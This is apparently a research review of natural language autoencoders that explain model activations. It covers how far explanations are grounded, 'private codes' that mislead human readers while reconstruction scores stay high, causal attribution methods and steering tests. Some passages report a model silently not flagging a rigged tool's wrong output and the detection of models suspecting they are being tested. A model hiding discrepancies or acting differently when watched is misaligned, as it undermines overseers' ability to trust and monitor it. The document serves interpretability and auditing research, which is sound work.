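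How specific a claim is may be a better guide to whether it is true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, report that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent for entities and 24 percent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true when they had also appeared at earlier tokens. However, the same verbalizer writes all ten explanations from closely related activations, so it can repeat a mistake, and a claim that appears in all ten has much weaker support than it would if the explanations were independent.

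### Flipping claims

In the audit of the Qwen-2.5-7B NLA, Dingeto flipped claims instead of deleting them. The score is based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With *h* for the original activation and *ĥ* for the reconstruction:

*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong to them. The grounding of a claim *c* is the fall in this score:

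grounding of *c* = *r*(full explanation) − *r*(explanation with only *c* flipped)

The full explanations had an average score of 0.84, which is high. Dingeto then flipped 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out as salient, keeping only edits that changed nothing else. Very few of the claims turned out to be grounded:

| Threshold for the fall | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
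| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

About 32 of the 1,517 claims passed the middle threshold. Noise can't explain them, because flips with no real effect moved the score by less than 0.017 in 95 percent of cases.

Low sensitivity might explain why so many claims failed, but noise doesn't. In a control, Dingeto appended possible topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction score. In only 28 percent of cases, this picked out a topic that the activation was known to encode. Dingeto therefore treats the percentages as lower bounds. If flips also detected only 28 percent of grounded claims, which is only a guess, the share at the middle threshold would be 2.1 / 0.28, or 7.5 percent, still a small minority.

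The details may also be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes to read information from activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts from the input about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for its general topic. Dingeto also applied the target model's output layer to activations for 316 false claims where the true value was a single token. That token ranked among the top 50 for 0.6 percent of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1 percent near the end of the model. If the activation contains only "some university", a verbalizer that has to name one can do little better than guess, and relying on that guess would not help the reconstructor.

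If single claims matter so little, something else must account for the score of 0.84. Dingeto looked for it by changing the whole explanation at once:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Words put in random order | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Masking the content words makes the reconstruction fail. The strangeness of a text full of gaps is unlikely to explain this by itself, because a text with its function words masked also has gaps and still scored 0.72. The reconstruction depends on the content words as a group, but changing one specific fact among them barely affects it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist.

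### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction depends more on true claims than on false ones, on average, while Dingeto found that it depends on almost none of them. These findings can both be true. Suppose that deleting a claim lowers the score by 0.10 for 5 of 100 true claims and 1 of 100 false claims, and makes no difference for the rest. The average fall is 0.005 for true claims and 0.001 for false ones, a fivefold difference, yet only 3 percent of the claims affect the score.

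The choice of edit may matter too. Deleting the claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* may make the reconstruction worse because it removes a mention of Korean history, while changing the title to a different Korean chronicle keeps that information and may have no effect. The claim would then look useful in the first test but not in the second, because the reconstructor uses the theme the claim implies rather than the specific title.

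In a random sample of explanations that Dingeto examined, about three quarters of the claims were already false. Many flips must therefore have replaced one wrong detail with another, which is unlikely to worsen the reconstruction. The two studies also used different NLAs and different kinds of claims. Dingeto audited a small model and looked only at specifics, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a far larger one and included themes. Running both tests on the same claims would be the simplest way to find out how much of the difference comes from the edit, but nobody seems to have done this.

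### False wording that works as a code

A false claim can also be necessary for the reconstruction. Dingeto studied this in small language models trained on artificial stories built from a template, so that the truth was known exactly. Each story names a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the person finds. The NLA reads an activation taken after the object but before the activity.

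In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation got almost everything wrong but still scored 0.94:

| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle (not yet mentioned) | 0.14 |
| shell | bead (not yet mentioned) | 0.00 |

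The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. This can happen because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together. If the verbalizer tends to write "market" when the activation has a certain property, the reconstructor can learn to restore that property whenever it receives "market", and the reward never depends on whether there was a market. The clearest case is "paint", since the story had not reached any activity when the activation was computed.

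Dingeto calls such wording a private code and adds that the term does not imply intention. These codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

An independent reconstructor can reveal a code. Dingeto trained one without using the pair's explanations and repeated the flips with it. In the parts that contained codes, the share of grounded claims was 53 to 89 percent with the original reconstructor and 8 to 23 percent with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the independent reconstructor were simply worse. The pattern was the same when the independent reconstructor was trained on differently phrased explanations.

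### Do released NLAs use private codes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing and translating the explanations reduced the Claude NLAs' accuracy only a little, so these NLAs probably don't encode much in their exact wording. But those tests would miss a code like the one in the Mia story, because a French translation would still mention a market, and the reconstructor could still treat it as a sign of something else.

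*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. If "forest" and "market" were swapped in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back before it started, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person reading the explanations would misread both words every time. The score depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the distinctions in the text, not on whether the words have their usual meanings.

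The paper also reports an experiment with two released NLAs, using about 95 conversations for each. The task was to pick a true description of a conversation from a set of candidates. One method used a reconstructor to turn the explanation and each candidate into vectors, then chose the candidate closest to the explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer, so there was no sign of a private code. For Gemma-3-12B, the jointly trained reconstructor did better as long as the true description kept its original wording, which suggests some private convention.

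Even without a code, the explanations gave little help in telling a true description from a nearly true one. When the alternatives to the true description described other conversations, methods that used Qwen's explanation or activation closed 58 to 74 percent of the gap between a baseline with shuffled evidence and a perfect result. When the alternatives were fluent variants of the true description with one or two claims changed, a language model judging from the explanation closed only 12 percent of the gap for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. With the transcript, the same judge closed 92 to 100 percent. This fits Dingeto's finding about gist, since a text that conveys the topic can identify a conversation without showing which details are correct.

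### Training the target model instead

Dingeto tried to fix the problem by changing the target model itself. The method is called RECAP, short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". While the target model trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from one of its layers, and their errors count toward the model's own loss:

total loss = next-token loss + *w* × loss of the predictors

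The weight *w* controls how strongly training pushes the model to keep the chosen facts readable. Dingeto then checks the result with freshly trained probes, since the original predictors may have adapted to the model.

In the story world, this worked almost perfectly. For the same story, the new explanation correctly named Mia, the forest and the compass, and flipping any one of the three lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33. No private codes appeared in any of the five runs, and the model became very slightly worse at predicting text.

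The results for a real language model, Pythia-160M, were more modest. With 64 chosen words, 44 percent of the words that a new NLA reported were in the recent text, compared with 6 percent for an NLA on an ordinary version of the model. The share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 points, down from 42, so much of the false but grounded wording remained. The verbalizer also left out much of what a probe could read from the same activation. Dingeto therefore recommends checking claims about the chosen words with a probe, which ranked true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time. The probe remained useful when Dingeto edited explanations so that the reconstruction score would not detect false claims.

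Like Counterfactual Training, RECAP has to be part of the model's training, so it can't help with a model that someone else has already trained. Its benefit covers only the chosen facts, so an auditor looking for a motive that nobody thought of in advance would gain little from it. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training without the predictors.

### Does training make explanations less true?

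In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for better reconstruction. One might have expected it to fall, because deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality during training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the standard method. A judge model split the explanations into claims and checked each one against the source text. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences, into an index of confabulation. Over training, this index correlated with the fraction of variance explained at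 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The index also includes writing quality, which got worse in the Claude NLAs too. But the share of unsupported claims, or the share of the text they occupied, also rose, by up to 11 percentage points. Zhang and Turner got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of correct claims fell from 21 percent after the supervised stage to 7.6 percent at the end. So the disagreement with Anthropic's flat rate is probably real. It may come from the size of the target models, the length of the explanations or the strictness of the judges, but no experiment has separated these.

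The explanations became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a similar one that gives a different answer to some question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to who lent the book. A judge given only the explanation got better at choosing the right answer as training went on. False claims can also be informative. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three made-up names instead, including "Tracy Ellzell", but all of them conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name.

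Zhang and Turner tested how far this can go by starting an NLA on falsehoods. For the supervised stage, they asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to each text but entirely false, and then trained with the usual reconstruction reward:

| Descriptions in the supervised stage | Variance explained at the end | Correct claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

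The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many correct claims as the other. Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The false claims may still be related to the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, as in the Mia story. Or the reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true fragments, since Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to get everything wrong.

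Training does remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every starting description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence was the same for every activation, so it contained no information about them, and it took up space in explanations limited to 150 tokens. It vanished within the first 12 percent of the reconstruction training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions through metaphors, mentions of the city fell to 9 percent of explanations over about the same period and to 0.6 percent after twice as much training. The reward thus discourages useless text that takes up space, but it does not penalize a false detail that varies with the activation in a way that helps reconstruction.

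### An informative claim that earns no reward

A true and useful claim can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give the example of an imaginary activation with two numbers that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" gives a good deal of information because it rules out two of the four directions.

The reconstructor has to commit to one estimate. If it knows the direction is horizontal and guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it knows nothing and guesses "right", the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, when all vectors have length 1, the smallest achievable error is

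2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining possibilities)

The average of right and left is zero, and so is the average of all four, so including "horizontal" does not increase the reward. Training a verbalizer on this reward therefore does not encourage it to include the word.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a hint about the activation and rewards explanations that help it interpret the hint:

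1. Add random noise to the activation.
2. Give the reconstructor the noisy activation and the explanation, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Do this at many levels of noise and add up the squared errors.
4. Reward the verbalizer for explanations that make the total small.

Suppose the true direction is "right" and the noisy version lies near (0.55, 0.50), about as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the reconstructor's estimate falls between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the estimate improves. Over all noise levels, the reward for "horizontal" comes to about log 2, the information gained by narrowing four possibilities to two.

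Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the standard method on all three models. For the accuracy figures, a judge answered questions about the source text with only the explanation to go on:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard → Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% |
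| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The explanations contain fewer false claims and are about as informative, but most of their claims still lack support in the text. It is not obvious why the new reward has this effect. The four-direction example shows that it can reward more kinds of information, but as Lek and colleagues admit, it still favors any wording that helps predict the activation, even if that wording is false. Their experiments measured whether claims were true, so they don't show whether the reconstruction now depends on more of them.

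### Rewarding true claims or grounded ones

A more direct approach is to pay for truth. The brief factuality training by Bazzani and Mossing lasted 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones. A judge gave each explanation a score from 1 to 9, and the reward became

reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (judge's score − 5) / 4

The researchers chose the small factor so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Apart from the slight increase in vagueness, the one clear drawback was that the NLA less often reported concepts that they had added to the activations. That makes sense, because such a concept is in the activation but not in the text, and the training favored claims that the text supports.

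Rewarding true claims doesn't make the reconstruction depend on them. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding grounding directly, and the reward rose both times. But a separate audit found the same small share of grounded claims as before, between 1.4 and 4.6 percent depending on the threshold and method. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. How an explanation is divided into claims can therefore affect training as well as testing.

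### Is one claim enough?

Deleting or flipping a claim tests whether it is necessary for the reconstruction. Testing whether a claim is sufficient would require giving it to the reconstructor alone. A low score would be hard to interpret, because a lone sentence such as "The verse is about a rabbit" is out-of-distribution for the reconstructor. In Dingeto's results, the reconstructor scored only 0.27 when it received the original text instead of an explanation, although the text contains everything the explanation was meant to convey. The reconstructor that Bazzani and Mossing trained on raw text did much better with only 12 tokens of it. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and measures differ, but familiarity with the input probably accounts for much of the gap.

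Researchers have come closer to testing sufficiency with whole paragraphs. In released NLAs for open models, explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing the first two paragraphs harms the reconstruction only a little, while removing the last harms it a lot. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA whose starting descriptions contained only the last paragraph, and it explained 0.67 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, but it also changed the verbalizer, which may have moved information about the topic into the remaining paragraph.

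*NLA thought anchors* seems to contradict this, since it finds that the first sentence matters most for reconstruction. The method may explain the difference. If the paper resamples sentences, as the original *Thought Anchors* did, the verbalizer writes a new continuation after each change, so changing the first sentence can alter the whole explanation, whereas deleting a paragraph leaves the others unchanged.

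The natural remedy for single claims would be to train a reconstructor on partial explanations, much as Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with missing words. No published study seems to have done this, so the following is only a proposal:

1. Keep the target model and the verbalizer fixed, generate many explanations, and divide them into claims.
2. For each explanation, pick a number of claims to keep, from none to all, and then choose that many at random.
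3. Train a copy of the reconstructor to estimate the activation from the claims that remain.
4. Give it one claim at a time, and compare the score with the scores for the full explanation and for an empty one.

The result could be a share:

sufficiency of *c* = (*r*(*c* alone) − *r*(empty)) / (*r*(full) − *r*(empty))

If the full explanation scores 0.80, an empty one scores 0, and "The text is a poem" scores 0.20, that claim alone achieves a quarter of the full explanation's score. A random claim of similar length from the same explanation would be a fair comparison. Because the claims to keep are chosen at random, their selection can't leak information about the activation, unlike the choice of which words to remove in ROAR, which could.

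The objection that retraining produces a different model is weaker here, because the target model under study stays the same and the reconstructor is only a measuring instrument. However, the retrained copy would show how much information a claim contains, not how much the original reconstructor took from it. The copy could also learn the verbalizer's private codes, so at least one version should learn from a different verbalizer's explanations.

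Even with a well-trained copy, an informative claim could get a low score. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" would get a sufficiency of zero because it doesn't improve the best single estimate, even though it eliminates half the possibilities. Training a Flow-NLA reconstructor on partial explanations would address this, since it would score claims higher for ruling out possibilities.

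## What if several claims carry the same information?

If two claims carry the same information, deleting one has no effect because the reconstructor can get the information from the other. Deleting claims one at a time can therefore make both look unnecessary, even though deleting them together would change the reconstruction. The explanation of the carrot couplet mentions rabbits 13 times, so this problem is probably common.

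Dingeto found that very few specific claims were grounded. Redundancy may explain part of this, because flipping one claim doesn't change other text that carries the same information. The invalid edits made many more claims look grounded. Some of them may have changed both a claim and the text that repeats its information, or they may just have changed something else that mattered.

Units can also work only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a classifier rates as positive. Methods that assign each word a single score treat both "never" and "fails" as positive. But masking "never" makes the rating negative, so "fails" contributes to the positive rating only when "never" comes before it, which testing "fails" alone would not show.

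### Four invented claims

Here is an invented example based on the couplet. An explanation contains four claims:

- A: The model is planning a rhyme on "rabbit".
- B: The subject is a rabbit.
- C: The text is a humorous couplet.
- D: The text mentions a white jacket.

Claims A and B carry the same information, and D is false and doesn't affect the reconstruction score. Including A, B, or both adds 0.30 to the score. C adds 0.40, plus another 0.10 if it appears with A or B. The full explanation therefore scores 0.80.

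| Claim | Fall when deleted | Score alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.467 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.333 (sum) |

The fall in score when a claim is deleted is the right measure for an editor who wants to cut one claim and keep the rest. Cutting either A or B alone doesn't lower the score, but cutting both halves it. The falls for the four single claims add up to only 0.50 because they leave out the information about the rabbit, which A and B share.

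Scoring each claim alone measures how much the reconstructor can recover from that claim. These scores add up to 1.00, more than the full explanation achieves, because they count the rabbit twice. They also leave out the 0.10 that C adds when combined with A or B.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values divide the total score among the claims. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then have to split the winnings. To calculate them, start with an empty explanation, add the claims one by one, and record how much each raises the score. Then do the same for every possible order and take the average. D never adds anything, so six orders are enough here:

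| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.467 |

In general, with *n* claims and *v*(*S*) for the score of a set of claims *S*:

Shapley value of *c* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *c*) − *v*(*S*) ]

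The sum covers every set *S* of the other claims, including the empty set. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the claims in *S* come before *c*.

Shapley values add up to the full score, a property called efficiency. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that single deletions lack this property, although they treat interchangeable units equally and give zero to units that never contribute. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among AI agents working as a team. In one case, the reference values for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, but single deletions gave 0, 8 and 0. If every agent has an identical clone, single deletion gives every agent zero, because the clone still does the missing agent's work.

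However, a Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any particular edit. Deleting A from the full explanation doesn't change the score, and A alone scores 0.30, so A's Shapley value of 0.167 matches neither result. Repetition also divides the credit among more claims. If 13 claims about the rabbit were interchangeable, as A and B are here, each would get about 0.024, hardly more than the 0.017 that Dingeto found could come from edits with no real effect. An auditor who sorted the claims by Shapley value might then overlook the rabbit because the verbalizer had mentioned it so often.

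### Is a redundant claim a cause?

A and B are a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn it down. Under the usual legal test, an arsonist caused the fire only if it would not have happened but for that arsonist's match. The other match would have burned the forest anyway, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

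Halpern and Pearl let us run the test in an altered situation. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would depend on the first match, so the first match is a cause. They also require that the first match still lead to the fire when any of the altered facts are restored, because otherwise almost anything would count as a cause. For the four claims, we delete B and then measure what A contributes. Deleting A as well lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, so A counts as a cause, and B does by the same reasoning.

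*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that other facts may be held fixed only as they actually were. We can no longer suppose the second match away, so the two matches together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the forest needs both matches to burn, each is a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that the new definition separates these two situations, which the old one treats alike.

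The newer wording seems better for explanations. A reader told that A is load-bearing will expect the score to fall when A is deleted, and it doesn't. "A and B are jointly necessary, and either can replace the other" is longer but correct. The philosophical question remains open. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

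A reconstructor might also use A and turn to B only when A is missing. Philosophers call this preemption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if Suzy's had missed. Preemption would produce exactly the same scores in the table as overdetermination, so deleting claims can't distinguish the two. That would require looking inside the reconstructor.

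Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that single ablations systematically miss redundant causes inside neural networks. Researchers had already found preemption in these networks, where one component takes over when another is removed, but Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Several components usually add to an effect, so removing one changes it measurably. If repeated claims behave the same way, deleting one mention of the rabbit would lower the score slightly, but a test with a threshold of 0.05 would still miss the drop.

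### Sets that are just enough

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes some newer accounts of causation that define a cause as a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the effect. By that definition, A is a cause because A and C together are sufficient and C alone is not. This suggests listing the sufficient sets instead of scoring the claims.

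A minimal sufficient set is a set of claims that keeps the score at or above a chosen threshold when none of its proper subsets does. With a threshold of 0.70, the four claims have two such sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, so C is indispensable, A and B are interchangeable, and D is useless. These results depend on the threshold. At 0.30, the minimal sets are A alone, B alone and C alone.

Watson and colleagues prefer such sets to Shapley values, which average over many combinations the user hasn't asked about. Their method, LENS, goes through the possible sets in an order the user chooses, such as smallest first, and keeps those that produce the outcome often enough. It then calculates the share of all cases with that outcome that the sets cover. The four claims can be present or absent in 16 combinations, six of which score at least 0.70. {A, C} covers four of the six, and the two sets together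 cover all six. A low share would mean that the list is missing another way to get the same result.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, find what they call sufficient input subsets without trying every combination:

1. Mask the unit whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. Repeat until everything is masked.
2. Restore the units in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored units form a sufficient set.
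3. Mask that whole set and start again with the remaining units.
4. Stop when the remaining units can't reach the threshold.

In one beer review, this produced three separate sets of words, each enough for a neural network to predict a good rating for aroma. A single ranking of the words would not have shown that the review contained the same verdict three times.

Because each search starts with the earlier sets masked, no two sets can share a unit. Carter and colleagues chose this to limit the computation and keep the list short, but it can make a useful claim look useless. With the four claims and a threshold of 0.70, the method might find {B, C} first. With C masked, A can't reach the threshold, so A appears in no set, just like D.

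The method also has the out-of-distribution problem. Its first step closely resembles the input reduction that cut a question about Tesla down to the word "did" without lowering the model's confidence, so "did" would count as a sufficient set under most thresholds.

### Searching when there are too many combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each additional claim. The table shows how many edited explanations the reconstructor has to process:

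| Test | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each claim | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Delete every pair | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Find one sufficient set with Carter and colleagues' method | about 55 | about 210 | about 820 |
| Estimate Shapley values from 100 random orders | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Try every combination | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

*TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut for Shapley values, which is to estimate them from random orders. Single deletions take much less computation, so *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses both methods to select text for a model to read, considers them reasonable when computation is limited, though less accurate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all single-deletion effects at once. That would save computation, but the results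 for A and B would still be zero.

Another option is to search for the set of words that does best on a given test. Hase and colleagues developed a method for this called Parallel Local Search. It runs ten searches, each starting from a random set of the permitted size. At each step, a search tries a similar set it has not tried before and switches to it only if the score improves. The ten searches share about 1,000 passes through the model.

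This was the only one of the eight methods in their main results that consistently beat random search, which picks sets at random and keeps the best. On yes-or-no questions, with classifiers prepared by Counterfactual Training, its comprehensiveness was 0.48, compared with 0.36 for LIME and 0.32 for random search. LIME, which scores each word separately, did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This may be because the words with the highest individual scores don't necessarily make the best set, though Hase and colleagues did not test that explanation.

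This kind of search finds the most damaging deletions, which may not involve redundant claims. If it looked for the two claims whose joint deletion causes the largest fall, it would return C and any other claim, for a fall of 0.50. It would miss A and B, whose joint deletion causes a fall of only 0.40, even though they are the pair for which single deletions give the wrong result.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which sentences in a document led a model to write a particular statement. It removes many sentences at once, chosen at random, and records the probability of the original statement. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a linear formula that gives each sentence a weight. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because usually only a few sentences matter. For a 98-sentence document about Antarctica,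 32 runs were enough, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

The formula assumes that effects add up. They nearly did in the Antarctica case, where removing the two important sentences together had about the same effect as the sum of removing each. The assumption fails for the four claims. An ordinary linear fit to all 16 combinations gives A and B a weight of 0.175 each, C 0.475 and D 0. This improves on single deletion because A and B get some credit. But the formula predicts a drop of 0.175 from deleting A, when there is none, and a drop of 0.35 from deleting both A and B, when the actual drop is 0.40.

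Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear formulas are accurate in many cases. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of these formulas eventually stops improving as runs are added, while a method that allows for interactions keeps getting better. ProxySPEX trains decision trees to predict the model's output for randomly masked inputs, then uses the trees to identify the important combinations. It needs about a tenth as many runs as the earlier SPEX, which needed around 20,000 for 100 units. It works because combinations with large effects usually contain smaller combinations that also have large effects, so the trees can build up to them. A linear fit is a sensible first step, and its errors on new random deletions show whether interactions are worth pursuing.

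### Testing an explanation that repeats itself

Merge paraphrases before testing anything, and edit every mention of a merged claim together. This also uncovers interactions that redundancy hides. For two units *X* and *Y*, define

interaction = fall without both − fall without *X* − fall without *Y*

A positive result means that the units overlap, and a negative one means that they contribute something extra in combination. For A and B it is 0.40 − 0 − 0 = 0.40. For A and C it is 0.50 − 0 − 0.50 = 0, because B fills in for A and hides any interaction. When A and B are merged into one rabbit claim, the result with C is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so the merged claim and C contribute an extra 0.10 in combination.

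Merging A and B hides a difference between them, since A is about a plan and B only about a subject. The merged claim is necessary for half the score, but B alone would have given the same score, so the result is no evidence that the reconstruction depends on a plan. Anyone who cares about the difference should keep the two claims separate and report that the score doesn't distinguish between them.

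Claims with different meanings can also overlap. "The text concerns the Joseon dynasty" and "The names are Korean" are not paraphrases, but the reconstructor might infer from either one that the topic is Korea. After merging, it therefore makes sense to delete whole groups of claims on the same topic. As with rationales, each group needs a comparison with random groups of about the same length. If there are too many possible groups to test them all, random deletions can help identify which ones to test.

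A report should give the fall for each unit and each group tested, along with any interactions that stand out. Interactions are easier to get wrong than single falls because each combines four scores instead of two. Forty claims also form 780 pairs, so if 5 percent of them pass a test by chance, there will be 39 false discoveries. Any pair that looks interesting needs a second test with newly written edits.

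## Does the model's behavior depend on what a claim describes?

The model's behavior can depend on what a claim describes, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it does, because a claim may help rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The most direct test is to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Researchers have tried this with edited explanations in a few cases. The edits often changed what the model wrote, but it is less clear that they did so by changing something the model was already relying on.

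### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction score measures how well a description identifies an activation, not how well it explains the activation. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person, but the description doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

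The standard they prefer comes from an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part, the answer should have stayed the same.

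Suppose two explanations describe this activation as "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. But only "the state where Dallas is" indicates how the model got from the question to the answer. The deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they tested only claims about the input, not claims about what an activation does.

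The best reply is that words about an activation's role sometimes matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but deny that it supports the score. They say the new word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and a word that misdescribed that activation would have scored just as well. The researchers learned something about the model only by steering it and observing its output. This answer seems right, but NLAs still have an important use, because the reconstructor can turn a sentence into an edit that researchers can try on the model.

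Anthropic's researchers also use evidence besides the score. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its activation explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the output, supported this.

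These checks are harder for the claims auditors care about most, such as the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the explanations became less common or stayed level in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. They also computed a vector from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this vector to the activations made signs of suspicion more common on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them less common.

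Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state tracking artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. This objection is strong against the rewritten prompts but weaker against the vector, which came from an explicit statement about testing. Both experiments measured the explanations, so they don't show whether a suspicion of being tested affects what the model does.

### Steering with an edited explanation

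A behavioral test of a claim has six steps:

1. Have the verbalizer explain an activation *h*.
2. Edit the claim and leave the rest of the explanation alone.
3. Have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations.
4. Subtract the original reconstruction from the edited one.
5. Rescale the difference and add it to *h*, at the same layer and position.
6. Let the model continue many times, and compare its outputs with those it produces without the edit.

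In symbols:

Δ = *ĥ*_edited − *ĥ*_original

new activation = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength *α* is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. Adding the difference to the activation, instead of replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, keeps the information the reconstructor failed to recover.

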